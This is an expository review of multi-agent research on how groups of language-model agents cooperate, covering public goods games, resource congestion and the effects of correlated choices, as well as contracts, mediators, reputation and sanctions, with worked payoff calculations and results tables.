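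A final round tested whether the cooperation lasted. Each agent entered a one-round game with "9 new strangers" and no anchors, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Overall, agents from groups with anchors contributed no more than those from groups without. Contributions depended far more on the model. Gemini stayed generous, DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. The exception was GPT-4.1 agents that had played with two anchors and visible contributions. They gave about 2 tokens more than the other effects in the analysis would predict.

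This shows that the anchors' influence mostly didn't follow agents into a new group. It doesn't show what would happen if the anchors stopped being unconditional and the old group kept playing, which is closer to what a designer would want to know. The threshold model predicts that cooperation can last in that case. In the group of ten that is stuck at one contributor, turning any other agent into an unconditional contributor eventually brings in everyone. All ten then keep contributing even if that agent returns to its old threshold. If it stops contributing instead, the result depends on its old threshold. The group falls back to one contributor if that threshold was 2, but the other nine all continue if it was 9.

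Adding cooperative agents to a group raised cooperation among the other agents with some models and lowered it with others in an experiment in *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026). Five agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, ten rounds per pair. In some groups, two of the five were resilient cooperators, copies of the same model instructed to cooperate by default, answer defection briefly and then forgive. Their presence raised the ordinary agents' cooperation rate by 9 points across three reasoning models, which are trained to write out their thinking before they answer, and lowered it by 10 points across two models without this training.

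Another test by Jung and colleagues suggests a reason. They had each model play against fixed programs. The generous programs always repaid cooperation, while the extortionate ones repaid it only some of the time and never cooperated after a defection.

| Model | Cooperation with generous minus extortionate partners | Change in ordinary agents' cooperation when resilient cooperators join |
|---|---|---|
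| Qwen3 8B | +53 points | +14.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | +33 | +11.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +7 | −8.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | +2 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 | −11.5 |

The two models that clearly rewarded generous partners became more cooperative in a mixed group. Llama, which cooperated less with generous partners than with extortionate ones, became less cooperative. Five small models are too few to establish a rule or to separate the effects of responsiveness and reasoning training. But the test against fixed programs is cheap, so a designer could run it before paying for extra cooperators.

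The gains for Qwen and DeepSeek don't necessarily mean that those agents became more cooperative in general. In a group with two resilient cooperators, half of an ordinary agent's four partners are instructed to cooperate, so an agent that merely returns what it gets will cooperate more often. The ordinary agents also influenced the resilient cooperators, which in all five models cooperated 4 to 24 points less in mixed groups than in groups of their own kind.

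### When restraint does harm

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, one more cooperative act always raises the group's total payoff, but in a fishery, catching too little can leave the group hungry. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fish stock that grows fastest at half its maximum size. Agents must eat a fixed amount each round and starve if they run out of food. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent dies.

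Gupta and colleagues first compared all-altruistic, half-and-half and all-selfish groups of simple rule-based agents. The altruists aimed to harvest less. When fish regrew slowly, the all-altruistic groups lasted longest. When fish regrew quickly, mixed groups lasted longest, and selfish groups did better than altruistic ones because they avoided starving. Gupta and colleagues attribute the mixed groups' success to imitation. Agents copy the most successful members of their group, and a group that starts with more variety gives them more behaviors to choose from.

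They then repeated the comparison with seven language models, giving each agent a starting norm such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". With slow growth, altruistic groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer, while groups of smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting norm. With fast growth, groups of smaller models often survived longer when they started with selfish norms, and altruistic groups sometimes starved even though the fish stock was healthy.

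The share of altruists explained only 2% of the variation in survival time in either environment. The choice of model explained 6% with slow growth and 28% with fast growth. This doesn't show that composition is unimportant in general, because the agents could also punish one another and vote on a common norm, which would both tend to reduce their initial differences, and each condition had only ten runs. The result does suggest that a sentence about values at the start of a prompt steers a group less than a fixed share of agents whose behaviour doesn't change.

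### When agents learn in a mixed population

Before language models, researchers studied population composition with reinforcement learning, in which agents start with no strategy and learn one from rewards. The mix of agents therefore affects the strategy each one learns, as well as how the group behaves. They borrowed social value orientation from psychology, a measure of how someone wants rewards to be divided between themselves and others.

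McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed the orientation as an angle. An agent at 0° wants all the reward for itself, one at 45° wants to earn as much as the others do on average, and one at 90° wants the others to get everything. During training, an agent's reward is

*U* = *r* − *w* · |*θ* − *θ′*|

where *r* is what it earns in the game, *θ* is its orientation, *θ′* is the angle of the actual division (the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by its own), and *w* is the weight of the preference. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which met in random groups of five. In a harvesting game, a patch of apples stops regrowing once someone eats its last apple. In a cleaning game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. The table gives the total reward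 per group and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same:

| Population | Harvesting: total | Harvesting: equality | Cleaning: total | Cleaning: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

In a population of pure altruists, every agent prefers that others get the apples, but some agents have to take them. Most agents learned to do the work and a few learned to collect the rewards, and they kept these roles in whichever group they were in. In the cleaning game, mixed populations with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much in total and shared it far more evenly.

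McKee and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, which they credit for results like these. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the benefit may come from having agents that are highly but not completely altruistic. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and mixed populations, mixing made little difference to the totals. Among mixed populations with a high average orientation, those with a wider spread of orientations had a somewhat higher median reward in the harvesting game. The cleaning game showed no significant effect of this kind.

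What does a selfish agent learn from such company? Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained partners with various orientations, froze their behaviour, and then trained a purely selfish agent against them. They did this in several games, including three whose payoffs reward different responses to a cooperative partner:

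- In the stag hunt, an agent gets 4 if both cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone, and 2 if it defects. Cooperating pays if the partner cooperates more than half the time.
- In Chicken, cooperating earns 3 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, while defecting earns 5 and 0. Defecting pays if the partner cooperates more than half the time.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3 or 0 and defecting earns 5 or 1, so defecting pays whatever the partner does.

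The selfish agents learned to adjust to their partners in games like the stag hunt and Chicken, which helped them in some situations with partners they had never met. In the prisoner's dilemma, they learned a single fixed behaviour regardless of their partner. If an agent responds only to payoffs, adding cooperators to its training should push it towards cooperating in a stag hunt and exploiting the cooperators in Chicken.

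## Diverse or identical agents when a resource is limited

In Chicken, the two players earn the most in total if one cooperates and the other defects. Users of many shared resources also do best by choosing differently. If seven electric cars share two charging points, ideally two cars ask for a charge at any time. Wireless devices that share a channel and households that run appliances at peak hours are in a similar position. Agents that reason alike can easily settle on a date format, but they may all ask for a limited resource at once.

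Researchers often model competition for a limited resource as the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded. In each round, *N* agents decide without communicating whether to ask for one unit of a resource with capacity *C*. In a common version, an agent gains a point if it asks and demand stays within capacity, or if it holds back and demand exceeds capacity. Otherwise it loses a point.

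### What correlated choices do to demand

Suppose seven agents share a capacity of 2 and each asks with probability 2/7, so that average demand equals capacity. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the variance of total demand:

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *p* is the probability that an agent asks, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' choices. The variance is about 1.4 if the agents choose independently (*ρ* = 0) and 10, seven times as large, if they always make the same choice (*ρ* = 1).

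| | Independent choices | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of demand | 1.4 | 10 |
| Rounds with overload | 32% | 29% |
| Average demand beyond capacity, per round | 0.46 | 1.43 |
| Rounds in which nobody asks | 9% | 71% |

In this example, overloads are slightly rarer when the agents move together, although Mori and Johnson conclude that correlation makes overload more likely. The overloads are much larger, however, because all seven agents ask at once, and the resource is idle in the remaining rounds. A designer who counts only how often overload occurs would miss both the size of the overloads and the idle rounds.

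### Johnson's five levels of sophistication

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested whether more sophisticated agents share a resource better. Seven agents competed for a resource with a capacity of 1 to 6, and were not told the capacity or the number of agents. Each agent's language model received the demand in recent rounds as a list of digits and predicted the next digit. Code outside the agent, which had access to the capacity, then added up the model's probabilities for every digit up to that capacity, giving the model's estimate of the chance that there would be room.

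Each agent also had a disposition between 0 and 1. If the model puts the chance of room at 80%, an agent with disposition 1 (a follower) asks with a probability of 80%, one with disposition 0 (a contrarian) asks with a probability of 20%, and one in the middle tosses a fair coin. Johnson compared five set-ups:

| Level | Models | Agents adjust their dispositions | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
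| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2, and simulated the others 20 times each, with 500 rounds per run. When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, level 1 overloaded the resource least and level 2 most. When capacity was more than about 60% of the number of agents, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded it. The curves for all five levels cross near a capacity-to-population ratio of 0.5, and they cross at the same ratio in simulations with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson says a city with seven cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software, but with five stations it should invest in different models and learning.

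At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group whose members move together adds to the variance of demand in proportion to the square of its size, so this split gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 49 for seven agents moving together and 7 for seven independent ones. Johnson uses this to explain why level 5 overloads a scarce resource less than level 4 does. The opposition between the groups explains the crossover. If one group asks whenever the other holds back, demand is always 3 or 4, depending on the loner, so it always exceeds a capacity of 2 but never a capacity of 4.

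### How much a coin explains

Level 1 doesn't use language models. Each agent tosses a coin that comes up "ask" with probability *C*/*N*, so the agents choose independently. The experimenter has set them to the right rate, using information that agents at the other levels lack. Seven programs from seven vendors would do just as well if they tossed coins with the same probability. Johnson's result therefore supports independent, well-calibrated choices under scarcity. It doesn't support using identical models, since the agents at level 2 are also identical and do worst.

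A coin can also produce the crossover. The table compares level 1 with seven agents that toss a fair coin and ignore the capacity:

| Capacity | Overload with probability *C*/7 | Overload with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between capacities 3 and 4, at a ratio of 0.5. Levels 4 and 5 may behave much like the fair coin, because their dispositions start evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If the models make the same forecast, followers and contrarians cancel out, and the average probability of asking is one half whatever the forecast is. Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stays around 3 to 4 even when there is room for more, and that level 5 overloads a capacity of 1 in 91.5% of rounds. Its low overload rate when capacity is plentiful therefore comes at least partly from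 leaving capacity unused, which the overload rate doesn't measure. Canceling between followers and contrarians can't explain the results at level 3, which has no contrarians.

The models are also old and tiny. They come from the GPT-2 (2019), OPT and Pythia families and have 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson argues that cheap devices without a reliable connection can run only small models. But at level 5, code added outside the models forms the groups, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form them on their own.

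### Do larger models do better?

Johnson cites the experiments by Mori and Johnson as a check on larger models. In groups of four with a capacity of 2, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same vendors did so in 53.8%, and agents that each flipped a calibrated coin would do so in 31.25%.

This is weak evidence that size does harm, because the runs may also have differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned and in how the experimenters added randomness, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. Personality certainly affected the overload rate, which in groups of three larger models with a capacity of 1 was 25% if all were cautious and 89% if all were optimistic.

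The coin is also a hard benchmark for agents that try to maximise their own points. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium of the four-agent game, each agent asks about 65% of the time, and overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as this equilibrium, so their overloads may be due more to the payoffs than to poor reasoning.

Groups can overload the resource even when their agents act almost independently. Mori and Johnson calculated that the optimistic groups were equivalent to 2.98 independent agents out of a possible 3. These groups overloaded the resource because each agent asked for it in most rounds, so making the agents more independent wouldn't have helped.

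### When everyone has the same good evidence

Correlation was clearly the problem in an experiment with much newer models. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round to go, and the group could finish eight of them, six on A and two on B. Every agent received the same record showing that A had just processed a job.

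GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their requests to server A, leaving server B idle or nearly idle, and finished about six jobs per group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but favoured the smaller one, and finished 4.9 jobs per group. If each agent had independently chosen A with 74% probability, groups would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

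Sending every job to A isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that joins eight others there has a six-in-nine chance of finishing its job but would be certain to finish it at B. The agents didn't know how many others remained, but telling Luna and Haiku that there were nine didn't solve the problem. Sol and Opus reasoned before answering and still crowded onto A. None of these agents had misread the evidence, so this problem differs from a group vote, where diversity helps by cancelling out errors.

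Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The average number of jobs finished was:

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
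| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns used the same set of prompts, distributed differently among the groups. Sol and Gemini sent almost the same share of requests to A in both conditions, but with different numbers, the requests to B were spread across groups instead of coming from a few groups whose members all chose B. Copies of one model can therefore divide up a resource if their inputs differ, although Haiku's choices did not depend on the number and Luna's barely did.

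*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows more clearly how a number can have this effect. Groups of four agents had to decide who would take part in an activity, with a target of one third of the group. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat an identifier in the prompt as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had a private random identifier, this worked about as well as independent choice. When the agents shared one identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Even when the agents were explicitly told to choose randomly and independently of the others, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

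Giving agents different identifiers isn't always enough either. Some common formats begin with the time of creation, so identifiers created together are all low numbers. About 95% of the agents given these identifiers took part.

### Different information, and who benefits from it

A designer can also vary what agents are told. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose repeatedly between two roads. The trip takes 60 minutes if traffic splits evenly and nearly 100 if everyone picks the same road. When the agents learned which road had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When they were also warned that many other drivers would see this information and switch, the average rose to 95. About 96% of agents then used the same road, although any of them could have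 saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The same warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Warning only some of the agents worked much better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, travel time was 71 minutes when every agent saw only the previous day's travel times, 65 when five agents got the warning instead and the other 15 still saw travel times, and 95 when all 20 got the warning. Agents that saw travel times chose the less crowded road about 70% of the time, while warned agents chose it about 4% of the time, so a group with roughly 30% warned agents splits almost evenly between the roads.

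Groups of 20 people managed without such help, averaging 62 minutes even when all of them received the warning. Some habitually took the less crowded road and others habitually avoided it, which may have kept the traffic balanced. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so most of the improvement over an all-agent group went to the minority that behaved differently. With 15 people and 5 agents, both averaged 61 minutes.

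### When only some users deploy coordinating agents

In practice, users decide for themselves whether to install an agent that coordinates with others. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) studied this for household electricity in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*. In their example, two households each want to run an appliance for ten hours from the same time. If both do, the high demand doubles the price and each pays $500. If one waits until the second half of the day, each pays $250 for electricity, but the one that waits also suffers an inconvenience valued at $300. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $800, but neither household wants to be the one that waits, because it would be $50 worse off than if both ran their appliances at once. If they take turns waiting, each averages $400 a day.

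Perera and colleagues designed learning agents that get an extra internal reward when they give way at a cost to themselves and both their own costs and the group's fall afterward. The agents need to know only total demand and prices, which are public. The researchers simulated a population with this reward playing a simplified two-player game against a population without it, using replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Both populations ended up with lower costs than if neither had used the reward.

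However, the gains can be very unequal. In this game, a clash costs each player 1, while giving way costs a player 1.5 and the other player nothing. Someone has to give way first, and adopters are more likely to do so. If the chance of another round is 95%, the player who gives way first has an average cost of 0.77 and the other 0.73. At 51%, the averages are 0.99 and 0.51, so the first player saves almost nothing while the other saves about half. An adopter isn't worse off than before, but its user may reasonably ask why neighbours who installed nothing save more.

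In these simulations, every adopter faced a non-adopter, so the results don't show how costs would change as adoption grew from, say, 10% to 50% of households.

### When diversity helps

Spreading agents out is useful only if their preferred option can't serve them all in time. In the server experiment, suppose *n* jobs remain, A and B can process *a* and *b* jobs per round, and *h* rounds are left. If all agents keep choosing A, the number of jobs they needlessly fail to finish is

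min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*)

With nine jobs, capacities of 6 and 2, and one round, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. The loss falls to zero if there are only six jobs or if there is a second round. Ezaki and colleagues tested both of these changes and found no loss, even though every Haiku agent still chose A.

Where there is a loss, the agents have to respond differently to their situation, and using models from several vendors doesn't guarantee this. In the participation task, Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models, given the same identifiers, made the same choice in 91 to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. They didn't test mixed groups. Models from different vendors do differ on some tasks. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that GPT agents synchronized when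 they received numerical summaries of one another's positions but not when they received histograms, while Claude agents could show the reverse. A designer can easily check for such differences by giving each model the same inputs and counting how often the answers agree.

Diversity doesn't help if average demand is too high, as it was among the optimistic agents. Even with the right average, random differences leave some capacity unused. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a private number below 0.22 to use server B and all others to use A, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. A scheduler that could see all nine jobs and assigned seven to A and two to B would finish eight every time.

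## Contracts, mediators, reputation and sanctions

Agents have no reason to disobey a scheduler that sends seven jobs to server A and two to server B. An agent at A has a six-in-seven chance of finishing its job, and moving to B would lower that to two in three. In a social dilemma, however, an agent told to cooperate still earns more by defecting. To steer agents that care only about their own payoff, a designer has to make defection less profitable.

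### Fines

The simplest way to get agents to contribute is to fine them for each unit they keep. In the public goods game, where contributions are multiplied by *k* and split equally among *n* agents, keeping a unit earns 1 − *k/n* more than contributing it. Once the fine exceeds that amount, contributing is the dominant strategy. With *k* = 2, the threshold is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. It rises with group size because each contributor gets back a smaller share of its own unit, but it never reaches 1. A designer who doesn't know how many agents will join can therefore set the fine at 1.

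This assumes that the designer catches every keeper and never fines a contributor. If the designer instead catches a share *q* of keepers and wrongly fines a share *f* of contributors, the fine has to exceed (1 − *k/n*)/(*q* − *f*). With 64 agents, a designer that catches half of the keepers and wrongly fines a tenth of the contributors needs a fine above 2.42. Even if everyone contributes, each agent then loses an average of about 0.24 of its payoff of 2 per round to wrongful fines.

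Many designers have no power to fine agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four devices that leave agents free to act as before and need no outside money: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. A prisoner's dilemma shows how each one works. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0.

### Repetition

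In a repeated game, the same agents meet again and see what the others did before. Suppose another round follows with probability *δ*, and each agent cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating expects a total of 2/(1 − *δ*), while one that defects now expects 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). At *δ* = 0.8, these totals are 10 and 7. Cooperating gives the higher expected total whenever *δ* is above 0.5.

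Agents must not know which round is the last. If they do, they will defect in that round because defecting can't reduce their later payoffs. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn them cooperation in the last one, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Repetition requires no commitment from anyone, but this strategy is fragile. In the four-agent public goods game, if each agent accidentally keeps its unit in 1% of rounds, the first accident comes after about 25 rounds on average and ends cooperation for good. With 64 agents, it comes after about two rounds. Cooperation would last longer under a more forgiving strategy. But unlike in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, an agent that stops contributing to a public good punishes every member of the group, including those who did nothing wrong.

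### Reputation

With reputation, agents change partners every round but see a record of what their current partner did earlier. A defector loses out because later partners refuse to cooperate with it, even though it never defected against them.

An agent with a defection on its record may have exploited a cooperator or punished a defector. If partners shun it in both cases, self-interested agents will avoid punishing. A rule called standing separates the two cases. Every agent starts out good and becomes bad only if it defects when all its partners are good. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. To apply the rule, an agent needs to know who its partner's earlier partners were, how they had behaved toward their own partners, and so on back to the first interaction.

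### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that agents can allow to choose for them. It announces in advance what it will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of its only client if just one does. An agent's payoffs are then:

| Agent's choice | Other agent delegates | Other agent defects | Other agent cooperates without delegating |
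|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate without delegating | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other agent delegates too. An agent that delegates cannot change its move later, but the mediator never exposes it to exploitation.

In a large group, if a mediator requires every agent to delegate, a single refusal ends all cooperation. The mediator could instead contribute for its clients once 40 of 64 agents have delegated. With *k* = 2 and exactly 40 clients, each client earns 1.25 and each of the other 24 agents earns 2.25. No client leaves, because the mediator would then stop contributing and the leaver would earn only 1. No outsider joins either. The group is better off than if everyone defected, but more than a third of its members free-ride.

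### Contracts

In a contract, agents agree beforehand on payments to one another that depend on what they do. Suppose a contract between two agents requires a lone defector to pay its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. This makes cooperating the dominant strategy, and neither agent pays if both cooperate.

The requirement that both agents sign the contract matters. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that the prisoner's dilemma still doesn't end in cooperation if each agent can only bind itself to payments, without the other's consent. Contracts also require something that agents can transfer, so an assistant with no budget of its own can't compensate anyone.

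### One theorem for all four devices

Tewolde and colleagues unify known results about these devices in one theorem. It applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium *s\** and a combination of actions *a* that gives every agent a higher payoff than *s\**. In the prisoner's dilemma, *s\** is mutual defection and *a* is mutual cooperation. Under mediation and contracts, agents can obtain the payoffs of *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same holds under repetition and full reputation records if *δ* is high enough. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every agent's strategy remains a best response after any earlier moves, including deviations, which excludes threats that an agent would not want to carry out.

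The proof relies on a threat of reversion. Everyone plays its part in *a*, and goes back to *s\** if anyone deviates.

1. The threat is credible. Because *s\** is an equilibrium, an agent that expects the others to revert does best by reverting too.
2. Under repetition, a deviation pays at most some amount *G* once and costs *u*(*a*) − *u*(*s\**) in every later round. It is unprofitable if *G* ≤ [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] · [*u*(*a*) − *u*(*s\**)]. The right-hand side grows without limit as *δ* approaches 1, so some *δ* is always high enough. The argument for reputation is the same, with the standing rule deciding whom agents revert against.
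3. With a mediator or a contract, reversion is immediate. If one agent refuses to delegate or sign, everyone plays *s\** in that very round. The agent therefore compares *u*(*a*) with at most *u*(*s\**), and accepts.

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four devices. If the others always defect, an agent gains nothing in later rounds by cooperating. If nobody else delegates, delegating changes nothing, and a contract that the others reject has no effect. In Najib and Perelli's terms, the theorem guarantees weak implementation. A large enough fine achieves strong implementation, because universal contribution is then the only equilibrium.

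### How language models use the devices

Since theory can't tell which equilibrium agents will reach, Tewolde and colleagues tested it. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and told each agent to maximise its own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played three other games:

- In a public goods game, three agents share a pool with *k* = 1.5.
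- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Equal prices earn each seller that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2, so each gains by slightly undercutting the other until both charge 2.
- In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest with a second, which decides whether to share the returns.

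The researchers ran every match-up of models three times. Under repetition and reputation, agents saw up to three past rounds, and *δ* was 0.8. By the formula above, the trust game needs a *δ* of at least 0.625, the highest minimum of the four games. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the group voted. Each agent then decided whether to use the winning design, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract.

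The table gives average payoffs when all six models are equally common. Payoffs are scaled from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone cooperates, and in these games the scaled payoff is the same as welfare efficiency.

| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
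| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

On average, the devices score higher when an agent has to guess less about the others. Once a good contract is in force, cooperating is best whatever the others do. Delegating to a well-designed mediator is usually safe. When interactions repeat, cooperating benefits an agent only if its partners will respond to it. Reputation also depends on partners responding, but those partners are strangers. Uncertainty about other agents came up in 58% of the reasoning that models wrote under reputation, more than under any other device.

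Models also responded to reputation in ways the theory doesn't predict. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no record. The longer record, which the theorem requires, did slightly worse than the shorter one. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. A designer shouldn't expect a public review system to work on these models just because it has an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates.

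Repetition worked far less well in the public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because punishing one member's defection means punishing the whole group. Mediation also worked less well there, since GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate and a single refusal can be enough to stop a mediator from cooperating. Contracts were less affected, partly because one good proposal is enough if the group votes for it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good for a player as not contributing, whatever the others did.

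A high average payoff can hide unequal shares. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had kept their unit. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each agent earns when everyone contributes. Claude's result varied widely between repeats, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap still illustrates a risk specific to contracts, which can shift payoffs from an agent that negotiates badly to one that negotiates well.

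These averages also depend on an equal mix of models. They rose when Tewolde and colleagues let better-earning models replace the others.

### Why another benchmark ranks contracts last

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *GT-HARMBENCH* that mediators did the most to help models reach good joint outcomes, while contracts hardly helped. Their benchmark has 1,535 short stories about AI risks, each with two decision makers who each have two options. In one, a defence minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival state makes the same choice. Copies of one model play both sides. The score is the share of stories in which their choices produce the highest total payoff. Six models averaged 0.62 without any such mechanism. Adding a mediator raised the average by 0.31, and adding a contract raised it by 0.03.

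The prompts explain most of the difference. In the contract condition, each agent is told that the other has signed a binding agreement to cooperate, but the agent itself has signed nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate still earns more by defecting. In Chicken, the message makes aggression more attractive because going straight is the best response to a driver who is sure to swerve. Both agents read this message, and head-on crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

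The prompt in these stories describes the mediator as a respected third party that recommends the cooperative action, and nothing happens to an agent that ignores the advice. Tewolde and colleagues list such recommendations, along with one-sided commitments and non-binding talk, among the devices that leave defection the dominant strategy. The recommended action is nearly always the one the benchmark counts as correct, so a model that follows advice scores close to 1.

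The two studies therefore measure different things under the same names. *CoopEval* tests whether agents told to maximise their points can use binding devices, while the mediator result in *GT-HARMBENCH* shows how readily models take advice when they haven't been told to be selfish. Cobben and colleagues also tested prompts with penalties and with side payments. Unlike the advice, these change what the agent itself would earn, but both raised the score by less.

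Advice is easy to give, so a designer may as well try it first, but it may have little effect on an assistant whose user has told it to get as much as it can. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, both agents defected in 91% of games on average. They didn't test whether a mediator's recommendation would have changed this result.

### When agents pay for sanctions themselves

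A group without an outside enforcer can try to police itself. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 experiment on people to test whether language models would do so. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each joined one of two groups and then played a public goods game within it, contributing up to 20 tokens each with *k* = 1.6. In the sanctioning group, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

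If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent earns 15.4 more tokens by keeping all 20 of its tokens than by contributing them. One punishment from each of the six other members removes 18 tokens in total, which makes keeping them unprofitable. Rewards are much more expensive, since it takes 16 of them to make one agent's full contribution worthwhile.

Punishing is itself a social dilemma, however. All members benefit if free-riders start contributing, but each does better if another member pays for the punishment. Punishing costs a token and returns nothing in that round, and the experimenters reshuffled the agents' names every round, so no agent could earn a reputation for it.

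| Agents | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
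| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
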